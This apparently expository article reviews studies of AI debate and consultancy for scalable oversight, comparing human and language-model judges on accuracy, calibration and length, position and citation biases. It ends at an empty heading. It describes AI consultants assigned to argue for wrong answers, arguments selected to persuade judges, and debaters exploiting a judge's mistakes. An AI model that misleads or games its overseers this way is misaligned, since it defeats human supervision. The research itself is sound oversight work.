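# Human and language model judges in AI debate and consultancy studies

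## What a judge does in debate and consultancy, and why models often replace people

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who could not have settled it alone chooses between them. Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The judge is a person in some studies, but in many it is a language model filling in for a person. Studies with human judges and studies with model judges sometimes reach different conclusions about debate.

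Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will rate highly. This works when the raters can tell true answers from false ones, but otherwise it rewards answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose abilities exceed the supervisor's.

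*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI agents. In its game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the truer and more useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Their counting example shows why this might help a weak judge. Alice says how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which nobody could check by counting. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which one. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues showed that debate between perfect debaters can settle every problem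 in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory given unlimited time, if the judge is an efficient procedure chosen to suit the problem. A judge who inspects one answer with no opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

People are not efficient algorithms, and most disputes do not split in half so neatly. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and it leaves experiments to test whether that is true in any given setting.

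### One question, two procedures

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes transcripts that show what a judge has to work with. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and concern old science fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judge, have the story. One question asks who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they look for uranium, find nothing and eat lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

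The debate ran as follows.

1. Each debater wrote an opening argument without seeing the other's. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches. The first debater quoted the pair giving up after a morning's search and turning to their sandwiches. The second quoted Eddie explaining what goes on inside an atomic pile.
2. Both debaters read the opening round and replied. The first pointed out that Eddie gave his explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. The second quoted more of Eddie's physics.
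3. In the last round the second debater played down the timing and argued that Teena goes on learning throughout the story.
4. A human judge read the transcript, noted that the isotope talk seemed to belong to the dinner, and chose the first answer with 85% confidence.

In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one debater, the consultant. For the question about Teena, the experimenters would assign the consultant one of the two answers and double its word limit, so that the judge gets about as much argument as in a debate. If assigned the isotope answer, the consultant might quote Eddie on uranium atoms, and the quotation would pass the check. If the judge then asked for proof that the lesson took place on the hike, the consultant could quote the walk towards the foothills and some more physics. The judge would have to decide after three rounds in which nobody had mentioned dinner. Khan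 and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily have found convincing quotations for either side of this question.

Something similar happened with another story, in which nobody in town has heard of Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was a local guest using a false name, and it left out every line about his travels. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor and whether he might simply be a recluse, learned nothing useful from the replies, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

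Consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. This was meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, where an expert is sometimes dishonest and the person judging can't tell when. The even split also keeps the comparison with debate fair. Every debate has one right side and one wrong side, so a judge who ignores the arguments scores 50%. A judge who always agrees with the consultant also scores 50% with an even split, but would score 90% if consultants argued for the right answer nine times in ten.

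Consultancy is harder for the judge when the consultant lies well. When skilled human debaters played the experts, Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy for human judges after debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 played the experts, accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy, with no detectable difference. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), probably because it argued badly for falsehoods.

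The even split makes consultancy easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but an ordinary assistant isn't randomly assigned the answer it defends. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say the assigned version is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they also tested an "open" version in which the consultant argues for its own answer. In their view, strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over the judge's answers with no debater or consultant. A reported benefit of debate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it refers to.

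### What the judge lacks

In the Teena debate the judge lacked a text. This information gap is useful to an experimenter because the stories are fiction, so a person can hardly guess the answers from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. Whatever accuracy the judge reaches must therefore come from the debate. The drawback is that a future AI system will probably surpass its supervisors in more than access to documents, and may also reason or argue better than they do.

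A capability gap, where debaters and judge have the same information but the debaters are more able, is closer to that situation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before judges who were either non-expert people or weaker models. A judge in this setting may well know the answer beforehand, so it matters a great deal what the judge would answer without the debate. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. Kenton and colleagues instead had judges answer the question alone in a separate condition.

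Either gap may differ in size between a person and a model. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that a model judge may have seen them in training and could remember a plot that a human judge has never read. Carro and colleagues describe the capability gap in their study as largest for people and small open-source models, and smallest for the commercial models. When a person and a model gain different amounts from the same debate, part of the difference may come from what each already knew or could do.

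Studies also differ in how much the judge does. In a static protocol the judge reads a finished transcript, as in the Teena debate. In an interactive one the judge asks questions between rounds. Michael and colleagues also let judges decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Static debates suit comparisons between people and models because both can read the same transcript, whereas two interactive judges will ask different questions and end up with different transcripts. Static consultancy is odder because someone still has to question the consultant. When Khan and colleagues ran it with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the person only gave the verdict.

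### Scoring the judge

Accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. For consultancy, it is the average of the judge's accuracy with honest consultants and with dishonest ones.

In most studies, judges also report how confident they are. Calibration is how well that confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when reporting 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Judgements are grouped into bands of confidence, commonly ten percentage points wide, and the error is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of judgements in the band. A low error does not make a judge useful, because a judge who tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence also gets zero, the best possible score.

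The Brier score takes in accuracy as well. For each question, take the probability the judge gave to the chosen answer, subtract 1 if the choice was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; the score is the average, and lower is better. Take a judge who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time:

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Always saying 50% also scores 0.25, whatever the correct answers are, so overconfidence has cancelled this judge's whole advantage from being right far more often than chance. Had the same judge said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. In general, a judge with constant confidence *c* and accuracy *a* scores (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. Two equally calibrated judges can therefore have different Brier scores, which is a reason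 to look at both measures.

Selective accuracy is for cases where the judge may decline to answer. It is the accuracy of the judgements that remain after discarding those below a chosen confidence level, so judges score higher if they are less confident when they are wrong. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, dropping human judgements below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

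### Why models do the judging

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "human time is expensive", and the budgets of later studies support this. Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour and used more than a thousand hours of judging to collect 6,476 judgements. People also remember what they have read, so someone who has judged one question about a story can't safely be given another about the same story. This left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments. A model can judge the same question a hundred times with no memory of its earlier attempts.

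Recruitment adds to the cost when a study needs a particular kind of judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted people with definite views about COVID-19 and screened 650 candidates to find 68. Their 896 sessions took about eleven minutes each, or about 164 hours in total. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. They tested four model judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, under several protocols, using about five million calls to language models. They describe the judges as "stand-ins for human judges", give cost and speed as the reasons, and list the absence of people among the study's limitations.

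A separate reason for using model judges is that debate is meant to be a training method, and training needs verdicts on far more debates than people could read. Irving and colleagues expected a model to supply most of these verdicts after learning to predict human ones. They reasoned that this model need not be as clever as the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating. They also proposed checking it by showing the same debate to a person and comparing the verdicts. The model judges of Kenton and colleagues were existing language models given a prompt, with no such training on human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines weaker judges as a source of rewards for stronger models. In that role, the quality of the reward label matters more than any resemblance to a person, so a model judge can do its job well and still be a poor guide to how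 people would judge.

### Four tests of a stand-in

A stand-in is a model judge whose results are supposed to hold for people. It might match people in accuracy, in how much it benefits from debate, in the ranking of the protocols, or in its individual verdicts. A model can match people in one of these ways but not another, as some invented figures show.

| Judge | Unaided answer | After consultancy | After debate |
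|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Model C | 80% | 70% | 78% |

Model A scores ten points below people in all three conditions, so it still gives the right benefit of debate over either comparison. Model B matches people exactly after debate but understates the benefit because its accuracy without debate was already higher than theirs, though it ranks the three conditions correctly. An experimenter who had only Model C would conclude that debate does harm. A model that matched people in every condition would also get the benefit and the ranking right, but matching them after debate does not guarantee either.

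These percentages don't measure whether the model and the people err on the same questions. Two judges who each decide 80 of 100 debates correctly may agree on all 100, or on as few as 60 if their mistakes never coincide. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 68, so 70% agreement between a model and a person of that accuracy would be barely more than expected from unrelated mistakes.

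How closely a model judge must match human judges depends on what it is used for. Someone choosing between debate and consultancy for human overseers only needs a model judge whose results rank the two in the same order as human results would. Someone deciding whether debate is worth the resources it takes needs the model's results to show how much debate would help people, and someone estimating how often human overseers will err needs the model's error rate to match theirs. Training requires the closest match, because debaters that learn from a model judge will learn to exploit its particular mistakes, including ones people would not make.

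## People and models judging the same reading comprehension debates

Khan and colleagues ran the first large experiment in which people and language models judged debates about the same questions. They ran it between November 2023 and January 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was the most capable model available to them. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and was also the best of the model judges, but its scores don't show how well a current model would judge. The experiment's design remains more relevant, and Kenton and colleagues reused its set-up and prompts wherever they could. The measured benefit of debate depended on the comparison used. GPT-4-Turbo gained as much from debate as the human judges by one comparison and twice as much by another.

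### Questions, debaters and judges

The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY. Some readers had answered after only 45 seconds with the text, and *QuALITY* (2021) classes a question as hard if most of those readers got it wrong. Khan and colleagues took hard questions about science fiction stories and kept only those where every reader with unlimited time had picked the official answer and called the question clear. Of the four possible answers, they kept the right one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting, so judges couldn't rely on ruling out an obviously wrong answer.

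GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and the consultant. For each turn, it wrote sixteen versions of its argument. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and only the version it rated highest went into the transcript. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, roughly imitates what training a model to win debates might do. Every session lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument in a debate and 300 in a consultancy.

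Thirty people began as judges. In the first week they answered 24 easy questions, mostly to learn the task, and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped nine people, either because they agreed least with the other judges or because they wrote poor explanations of their verdicts. The remaining 21 each made about 110 judgements across seven smaller experiments over five weeks, again without feedback.

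The researchers then ran the test, which used 47 new questions and produced 953 judgements across static and interactive sessions. They generated a new transcript for each judge, so two people with the same question read different arguments.

The model judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. They judged without practice, with written instructions to weigh the arguments and distrust any quotation the software had not verified. Because models tend to favour an answer because of its position, each model judged every debate twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time.

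### The benefit of debate for each kind of judge

People were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo under every procedure. The lower half of the table is worked out from the three accuracies above it.

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided answer | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |
| Benefit of debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
| Benefit of debate over the unaided answer | 28 points | 28 points |
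| Share of consultancy errors removed | 45% | 48% |
| Share of unaided errors removed | 70% | 54% |

For human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant in both static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) sessions. This was a new result for AI debaters, as Michael and colleagues had found no such advantage when GPT-4 argued before human judges.

Debate raised accuracy above unaided answers by the same amount for people and the model, but its advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for the model. This difference arose because consultancy helped people more. A lone adviser who lied half the time raised people's accuracy 18 points above their unaided answers, but raised the model's by only 6. People therefore led the model by 24 points after a consultancy, compared with 12 points both unaided and after a debate.

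The pattern reverses when debate's benefit is measured as the share of errors removed instead of in percentage points. Debate removed nearly the same share of each judge's consultancy errors, but it removed 70% of people's unaided errors and only 54% of the model's. Both gained 28 points over their unaided accuracy, but people started with fewer errors, so the same gain removed a larger share of them. An overseer can use the point gain to estimate how many more answers in a hundred will be right, and the share to estimate how much of the original problem is left.

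A third measure allows for the fact that even a judge with the story makes mistakes. Khan and colleagues call it the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy after debate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy)

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered 28 of a possible 44.5 points, or 63%. The researchers did not give people the stories, so the human ceiling has to be estimated. *QuALITY* reports 89.1% on hard questions for people who had the text, and Khan and colleagues expected a higher score on their cleaner selection. Michael and colleagues, who filtered their questions in much the same way, estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%, based on how often their debaters thought the official answer was right. With that ceiling, debate recovered 86% of the possible gain for people, compared with 63% for the model.

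The comparison with the unaided answer is also weak in this experiment, because a judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing and almost any honest information would help. In earlier trials without this information gap, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 both argue and judge on ten standard question sets. Debate did worse than having the model answer alone on every set except TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Debate between GPT-4 debaters also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge. All the judges in these trials were models, so the results don't show whether people would have gained from the same debates.

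An experimenter who used GPT-4-Turbo in place of human judges would have correctly found that accuracy was highest after debate, lower after consultancy, and lowest for unaided answers. The experimenter would also have correctly estimated debate's benefit over unaided answers, at least in percentage points. But the estimates of debate's benefit over consultancy and of the error rate after debate would both have been twice as high as with human judges. The error rate after debate was 24% for the model and 12% for people.

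### Better model judges gained more from debate

Khan and colleagues also compared the four model judges with each other on 400 questions, using identical transcripts for all four. Accuracy after debate rose clearly from the weakest judge to the strongest. Accuracy after consultancy hardly rose, and the share of the gap that consultancy recovered fell as the judges improved.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In only 14%, the judge went along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. These mistakes suggest that skill at weighing evidence helps a judge less in a consultancy, where the key evidence may never come up, than in a debate, where the opponent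 has every reason to quote it.

People scored 78% in consultancy, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 54%. If better judges gain little from consultancy, a judge somewhat better than GPT-4-Turbo should score not far above 54%, so the trend across the four models doesn't explain the human result.

Best-of-16 sampling may be part of the explanation. GPT-4-Turbo chose which arguments to use, so dishonest consultants presented the arguments most likely to mislead GPT-4-Turbo, not the human judges. Khan and colleagues found that choosing from more versions of each argument made dishonest consultants more persuasive relative to honest ones, and made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate at judging consultancy. In debate, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it had chosen the arguments itself than when a different model, GPT-4-Base, had chosen them. If using the same model to choose and judge arguments lowered its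 consultancy score and raised its debate score, then some of its 22-point benefit from debate came from the experimental set-up.

A smaller experiment with 519 human judgements supports the idea that people and models are persuaded by different arguments. Khan and colleagues had used model judges' verdicts to give each debater an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling scored 141, a version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −60. Based on those ratings, Claude 2.1 should have beaten GPT-3.5-Turbo in about 69% of debates. But when people judged, the two produced very similar results, both clearly below those of GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that human judges would probably rank the debaters differently.

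The matching problem also affects the slope, because the strongest judge had also picked the arguments. That would steepen the line for debate and flatten the line for consultancy, which is the pattern they reported. It can't fully explain that pattern, since the other three judges picked no arguments. However, when Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on three tasks with hidden texts, stronger judges tended to do better under every procedure, including consultancy. Their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than with no help. The finding that accuracy after debate rises with judge strength has therefore held up better than the flat line for consultancy.

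### Letting the judge ask questions

People were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges in interactive debates can ask questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still in doubt.

The error analysis suggests a possible reason. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. Judges who have not read the story can ask for better evidence, but they can't ask for a particular line they don't know exists. During the project, 16 of the 21 judges answered a survey, and 81% of those who answered said they relied mostly on the quotations. A good question would then help only if it led a debater to give a better quotation.

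All four models were less accurate after interactive debates than after static ones. This is limited evidence that interaction harms model judges, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in every interactive debate and the other three models only read the finished debates. Those three models' results show how a judge performs when reading someone else's questions, whereas the human judges had asked their own.

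Longer debates also hurt the weaker models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped markedly when a debate went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady. Both effects might come from the same difficulty in keeping track of a longer exchange, although Khan and colleagues did not test that. In consultancy, however, extra rounds made model judges more accurate, perhaps because repeated questioning left them less inclined to go along with the consultant.

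Kenton and colleagues cited these results when they left interactive debate out of their study. For debates of this kind, the omission probably made little difference, because neither people nor models had benefited from interaction. This may not hold when the judge knows enough to ask a pointed question. A doctor questioning two AI systems about a patient, for example, has a better idea of what evidence should exist than someone asking about a story they haven't read.

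### Practised people against unpractised models

The people who judged with 88% accuracy had passed a screening, practised for weeks and earned a good hourly wage. Khan and colleagues screened them by how often they agreed with one another, without using the correct answers, because they wanted a method that would work where nobody knows the answers. They later found that ranking people by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Dropping the lowest-ranked people must therefore have raised the average, though by how much is unclear.

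The models judged without practice or example debates. In another trial, Khan and colleagues put up to four finished debates, each with the right answer, at the start of the judge's instructions. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Added to its 76%, that gain would halve the 12-point lead that people had after debate. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with examples, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant improvement in their judges with as many as six. Majority voting over repeated verdicts also raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy, and voting among people raised theirs. The fairest summary is that trained people beat an untrained model by 12 points, and that training accounts for some unknown part of that lead.

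The human judges were trained, so the comparison doesn't represent people in general. An untrained person might have scored much closer to the model, or below it. This may not matter much for scalable oversight, since anyone who relied on human judges for important decisions would presumably train them. It matters more for studies that recruit members of the public for a single session and then compare their results with these.

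### How far 47 questions can go

The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 47 questions. A model that judges a debate correctly in one order will usually judge it correctly in the other, so the two judgements add little more information than one. If each question counts as one observation, GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 88%. There are about 20 human judgements per question, but these are not independent either, because a badly argued answer makes the question harder for everyone judging it.

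The unaided score for people is even less certain, because it came from a separate experiment with 480 judgements on 24 other questions. The standard error would be about 2 points if the judgements were all independent, and 10 points if everyone had given the same answer to each question. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, so people's unaided accuracy could be several points from 60%, and their 28-point benefit would change accordingly. It is partly luck that this benefit exactly equals the model's. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable, since people judged both procedures on the same 47 questions.

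Two further sets of results support the main accuracy figures. In the eight experiments up to and including the test, which differed in their questions, prompts and word limits, human judges of static debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, and debate beat consultancy whenever the researchers ran both. The model's accuracy was similar on the larger set of 400 questions. Khan and colleagues report that voting there cut errors by 4 percentage points, or 19%, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo was right about 79% of the time without voting. People's lead of around 10 points over the model after debate therefore looks real. So does the model's larger gain from using debate instead of consultancy, although the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

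### Whether the models remembered the stories

The stories might also have been in the model judges' training data, as Michael and colleagues had warned, in which case there was no real information gap between those judges and the debaters. Michael and colleagues did not see this as a problem for debaters, who have the text anyway.

Khan and colleagues checked whether models remembered the stories by showing them only a question and two answers. A model that remembered them should beat chance (50%), but GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%. People scored 60%, even though most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s and the judges had probably never read them. They may have had a better sense of which answer sounded like a plot, and with 24 questions, they may also have been lucky.

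*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers wanted to teach a model the contents of QuALITY, so they first measured what existing models already knew. They asked 4,609 questions, giving the title and author but not the text. GPT-4 answered 51.3% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 44.8%, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the text, the models scored 86.1% and 72.6%. Because the text helped so much, Yang and colleagues judged the collection obscure enough for their purposes.

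Models could score that far above 25% without remembering the texts. The full dataset includes journalism, where general knowledge helps, and easy questions, where a reader can often quickly reject two of the four options. Khan and colleagues had removed the journalism and the easy questions, and had kept only the most tempting wrong answer. But Yang and colleagues also gave the models a title and an author, which could help a model recall a story that it would not recall from the question alone. The earlier check did not rule out this kind of recall in debates, because a transcript contains many names and quotations that might prompt it.

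The consultancy results make it unlikely that memory of the stories mattered much. Consultancy transcripts are also full of names and quotations. If these had helped GPT-4-Turbo recall the plot, it should have caught the dishonest consultants, but it scored only 54%. Memory would also have raised the model's score, so it can't explain why people did better. At most, it could mean that a little of the model's 76% came from something other than the debate, and that people's true lead was slightly larger than 12 points. A stricter test would use stories written after the models were trained.

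## Confidence and surface cues: where people and models err differently

After debate, human judges were 12 points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, and they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo, reading the same transcripts, was overconfident, as Khan and colleagues found it to be under every procedure they ran. This difference in calibration matters about as much as the accuracy gap for an overseer who plans to act on confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones elsewhere.

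### How sure each judge was

The confidence figures for people and GPT-4-Turbo come from different measurements. People entered a percentage between 5% and 95%. The researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo for a single letter, A or B, and compared the probabilities it gave each letter as its next output. These probabilities can reach 99.99%.

People's accuracy in static debates implies that they were underconfident. They were right in 94% of the judgements they made with at least 75% confidence, which were 65% of the total. Since they were right in 88% of debates overall, they must have been right in about 77% of the remaining judgements ((88 − 0.65 × 94) ÷ 0.35), all of which they made with less than 75% confidence. The 95% limit on confidence also helped to keep people from looking overconfident, because their average confidence in the first group could exceed their accuracy by at most one percentage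 point.

GPT-4-Turbo had no such limit, and its confidence was least useful in consultancy, where its accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence. If a judge says 95% and is right 80% of the time, an overseer can correct for this by lowering every figure, but only if the judge's more confident verdicts are also more accurate.

Part of the model's overconfidence may come from the set-up. The researchers measured its confidence with the same prompt they had used to choose the arguments, so each argument had been selected for raising the confidence they measured. In a debate, both sides' arguments were selected this way, so the effects partly cancel. In a consultancy, only one side's were, and the overconfidence was worst there. Human judges' confidence played no part in choosing the arguments.

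In every setting that Michael and colleagues studied, human judges who claimed at least 90% confidence were overconfident. In debates between people, judges who claimed at least 95% were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in those debates but overconfident when a human consultant advised them. Expected calibration error for final verdicts was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with human consultants.

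These judges had good reason not to overstate their confidence. They saw the right answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had assigned to that answer, minus a small penalty for extra rounds. Before that penalty, a judge who is right 88% of the time loses an average of 0.53 points per question by reporting 88% confidence and 0.81 by reporting 99%. The judges in the later experiment got no feedback after their initial training, yet they looked better calibrated at the top of the scale, probably in part because their scale stopped at 95%.

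People also seem to grow too confident when nobody argues the other side. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants read GPT-4's answer and could check it online. Their confidence in the answer rose after this research, even when it was wrong. An honest opponent would have pointed them to the evidence they missed, which may be why Michael and colleagues found people better calibrated in debate than in consultancy.

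*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that later model judges are still significantly overconfident, but the size of the problem varies. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most are ordinary language models adapted for this purpose. On everyday user questions, their calibration error ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst model was 90% sure on average but right 67% of the time. The best had a lower calibration error than the people judging human debates, though on a different task.

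When a question has no agreed answer, the calibrated response is to say so. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, put such questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but took sides far more often as judges, even though the instructions allowed a tie. When they judged debates, they tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were arguing. Such a judge may report high confidence after a debate even if the debate contributed little to that confidence.

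### Length

Khan and colleagues suspected a length bias when they had debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism, because the revised arguments won more often but were also much longer. To test the effect of length alone, they ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the debaters' Elo ratings rose markedly with the word target.

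The researchers took this as a preference for length over quality, though they admit the two are hard to separate. A 300-word argument can include more quotations than a 100-word one, and some of the extra quotations may be good evidence. They asked for 100 words and discarded any debate argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, so length can't explain much of the main result.

They never ran the same test on people. One of their smaller human experiments compared debates made of short arguments (80 to 110 words) with debates made of long ones (300 to 350 words), and people's accuracy stayed within the usual range. This shows that people can cope with long debates, but the experiment didn't test how they judge when one side writes more than the other. In the survey of judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge.

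Better evidence on people comes from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. The researchers asked eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, to play the poster and say whether each reply would change their view. Of the reply features measured, length was the best predictor of success with both people and models, with odds ratios of 1.46 and 1.36 respectively, where 1 would mean no association. Longer replies may have been better, but there is no sign here that people are less drawn to length than models are.

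Model judges no longer all have the same length bias. Lukassen and colleagues gave seven ordinary model judges pairs of answers, one of them known to be better, and changed one feature at a time. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. All five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, penalized padding and rejected some better answers because of it.

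Other audits of length bias disagree. *Judging the Judges (2026)* found that three models preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale, while Claude slightly preferred shorter answers and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. *Reliability without Validity (2026)* found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but it used one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against generalising. None of these studies used debates, but an experimenter who replaces one model judge with another could unknowingly switch from rewarding long arguments to penalising them, so word limits remain a sensible precaution.

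### Position

People and GPT-4-Turbo looked more alike in position bias, which Khan and colleagues measured by comparing accuracy when the right answer came first with accuracy when it came second. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest difference under every procedure. In the text, Khan and colleagues describe the position bias of GPT-4-Turbo and of people as similar, although one caption contrasts people's "minimal" bias with that of the models. Without a transcript to read, people were more affected by position than GPT-4-Turbo was.

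The human figure is less precise than the model's because the researchers had to compare different people instead of showing one judge both orders. Still, it makes sense that position would matter most to someone with no other basis for deciding.

GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when swapping the answers reversed its verdict, but in about a quarter of these cases it was more than 98% confident. Position therefore affected more than close calls. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would not have caught these high-confidence reversals, and an experimenter who ran each debate in only one order would have had no hint of them.

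Position bias has faded most in newer models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of the answers changed more verdicts than repeating the test in the same order did. The difference was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for the five models from 2026. *Reliability without Validity* also reports low position bias for recent models, with an average of 0.020 for three from Anthropic.

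The typed decision models still show position bias, even though most are adapted from language models and two are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which has little position bias as an ordinary judge. Across most of the cues tested, the typed models reversed 30% of the verdicts they gave with less than 60% confidence, compared with 3% of those they gave with more than 90%. For these judges, unlike GPT-4-Turbo, low confidence is therefore a reasonable warning of most reversals.

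In a debate where the two sides take turns, order also determines who can respond to whom. Rahman and colleagues found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o more than it affected the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Experiments on pairs of finished answers can't detect this kind of effect, so a judge with low position bias on such pairs may still judge debates unfairly.

### Quotations and citations

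In the reading comprehension debates, model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had not matched to the story, despite instructions to trust only matched ones. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy and changed their prompts to reduce it, but they don't say how often it happened.

They also do not list this fault, believing an unmatched quotation, among people's errors. The closest error they list is the opposite one. In 3% of wrong consultancy verdicts, an honest consultant's unmatched quotations contributed to the mistake. This is consistent with human judges following the rule, but GPT-4-Turbo debaters seldom made up quotations, so people had few chances to break it.

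In a further trial, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when it saw the debaters' arguments without quotations, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It did better with quotations alone than with both, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments because people would find bare quotations hard to follow, and they didn't test quotations alone on human judges. That test would be useful, since most of the surveyed judges said they relied mainly on the quotations.

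Newer models may have become biased against answers with citations. When Lukassen and colleagues attached an invented citation to the better of two answers, ordinary 2026 judges and typed decision models both rejected that answer too often. For the median typed model, accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. When the citation was on the worse answer, accuracy rose to 81% because the same bias then favoured the correct choice. Since every citation was fake and some were implausible, the test doesn't show whether the models would also reject answers that cite real sources. If so, they would be poor judges of debates in which honest debaters win by citing evidence.

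### The mistakes people make

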